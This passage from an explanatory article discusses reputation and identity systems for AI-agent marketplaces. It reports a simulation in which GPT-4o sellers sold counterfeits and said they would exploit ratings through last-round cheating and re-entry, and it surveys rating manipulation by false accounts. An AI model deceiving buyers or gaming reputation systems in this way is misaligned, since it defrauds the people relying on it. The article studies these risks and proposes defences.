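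| Message to sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| A loan payment is due that the seller can't afford | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants almost eliminated cheating in two of the cases but made little difference in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that lower margins narrow the advantage of honesty. But prices in the simulation were fixed, so the price-war message didn't change anyone's margin, and the threshold of one in four doesn't depend on the price. The message may have changed how GPT-4o behaved without changing how profitable cheating was. The result may also be due to chance, because the number of counterfeits varied widely across the five runs.

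Just as surprisingly, cheating with ratings alone (left-hand column) fell from 45.8 to less than 10 once sellers had the channel, even though the messages were meant to put pressure on them. This fall is larger than the one the warrants produced in the main comparison.

### What sellers said they would do

In the ratings-only market, Lei and colleagues also asked sellers in every round whether they would exploit five weaknesses of reputation systems. The share of answers in favour was:

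- 100% for selling poor goods in the last round
- 63% for re-entering the market to escape bad ratings
- 43% for selling poor goods at the start, before buyers had any record to look at
- 23% for cutting prices to build up a good reputation quickly
- 16% for cheating while ratings were delayed

The study treats these answers as intentions to manipulate, but the questions were leading. The question about the last round asked whether the seller would switch to low quality "to maximize your final profit". The one about re-entry told every seller that it had many bad reviews because of its past fraud, whether or not this was true. The one about prices described something sellers in this market couldn't do.

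The sellers behaved more mildly than they said they would. They re-entered the market an average of 10.6 times per run, out of 100 decisions. In the runs that Lei and colleagues compared with the warrant market, the ten sellers together made only 10 to 13 poor items in each round after the first, including those they labelled honestly. If all ten had switched to poor goods in the last round, as they said they would, they could have made 90. Their answers show that GPT-4o understands why a last round or a clean record is an opportunity to cheat. To find out whether it takes that opportunity, researchers would have to tell some sellers which round is the last, hide this from others, and compare how often each group cheats.

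### Proving who is behind an agent

Since free new accounts undermine ratings, a marketplace could try to establish who is behind each one. The available schemes verify quite different things:

| Scheme | What it verifies | What it leaves open | Cost to privacy and entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open registry | That someone controls a particular account | Who that is, how many other accounts they have, whether the agent works | Very cheap to join, but the record is public |
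| Registration with a card network | That the network has accepted the agent | Whether the agent serves its user well | New developers need the network's approval |
| Checks on sellers by a marketplace | A legal name, bank account and tax number | Whether the goods are any good | Sellers hand over personal documents |
| One pseudonym per person | That nobody has two certified accounts in the same market | Who the person is, and whether they are honest | Little loss of privacy, but no second chance |

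ERC-8004, the best-studied open registry for AI agents, started in January 2026 on the public blockchain Ethereum and soon spread to others. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its registered owner or operator can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined its first months on three blockchains, where people had registered more than 170,000 agents. Only 3% to 15% of these, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description and at least one working address where a customer could reach them.

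The ratings were even less reliable. Reviewers didn't need to have bought anything, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a purchase or a completed task. Owners could get around the ban on rating themselves by opening another account. The registry put practically no limit on the size of a rating. Its most-rated agent averaged 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and a single new rating of about −155,000 would have lowered that average to 0. Even with ratings capped at 100, the typical agent needed just one more top rating to reach an average of 90. Submitting a rating cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents.

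On each of three blockchains, Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups, because the accounts in each group had received their first money from the same source. Customers of the same crypto exchange could also share a source, so this doesn't prove that one person controlled each group. But many of the largest groups also gave the same scores with the same labels to one agent after another. On two of the blockchains, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings left more than three-quarters of the rated agents with no ratings.

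An ERC-8004 identity is also a token that its owner can sell. Friedman and Resnick mention work by Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a good name keeps its owner honest until the end, which would help with the problem of the last sale. But the buyer gets a record that somebody else earned.

### Ratings that cost money to fake

Some newer proposals let anyone create an identity but make false ones less useful. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives ratings from past payments instead of reviews. For Ruth, a seller's rating depends on chains of payments that link the seller to providers and buyers her agent already trusts. If Karl sets up 1,000 false customers who pay only him, they don't count, because no such chain reaches them. To connect them, he has to spend real money with sellers that her agent trusts.

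Ramji and colleagues tested this on 66 million payments by AI agents, totaling $6.1 million. For a group of 813 buyers, they estimate that manipulating the ratings would cost an attacker 20% of what those buyers spend. They describe this as about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard system that recommends what similar customers bought. The attackers were simulated, and real ones might find cheaper methods. Honest newcomers have no such chains either, so this system also puts them at a disadvantage until they build a record. It also requires payment records that others can inspect, which many buyers wouldn't want to provide.

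*AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar idea to spending limits. If an agent allows larger payments to highly rated sellers, whoever inflates a rating can take more money. The proposed protocol bases the limits on a network of trust between participants, so that opening more false accounts doesn't by itself increase what clients can lose.

Ratings can be inflated even without false accounts. Reid and colleagues warn that language models give praise too much weight when they pass on opinions about other agents, and suggest that platforms reward negative reports. They say no reputation system in use in August 2026 dealt with either this bias or false identities, and they think a solution would need an agreement between platforms.

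### Real names and permanent pseudonyms

Checking legal identities makes starting again much more expensive. Under the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, online marketplaces in the United States must verify the bank account, tax number and contact details of sellers who make at least 200 sales of new goods totalling $5,000 or more in a year. The largest of these sellers generally have to show buyers their name and address. A cheat can still set up a new company or pay somebody else to register, but that costs far more than a few cents.

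Such checks give Ruth someone to sue, which ratings don't. They also exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. If a marketplace requires buyers to pass them too, it can link everything Ruth's agent buys to her name.

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to get most of the benefit without this loss of privacy. An issuer checks each person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for each market, without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. They compare this to a person writing her chosen pseudonym on a letter and sealing it in an envelope with carbon paper. The issuer checks who she is and signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. She then has a signed pseudonym that the issuer has never seen. Cryptography can do the same with digital signatures.

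Anyone can still trade under an ordinary account, but buyers have reason to distrust those who do. Honest newcomers with a certified pseudonym no longer have to accept worse treatment at first, because a cheat can't get a second one. But nobody gets a second chance, which is harsh on a seller whose agent made a mistake it would not repeat. The scheme also depends on the issuer rejecting false documents and on people not selling their pseudonyms.

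For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the principal, because if each agent had its own, Karl could get a clean record by installing a new agent. But a record tied to Karl doesn't show which model he is using. He could build up a hundred good ratings with a careful agent, then replace it with one that invents rival buyers, and Ruth's agent would still see the same name and ratings.
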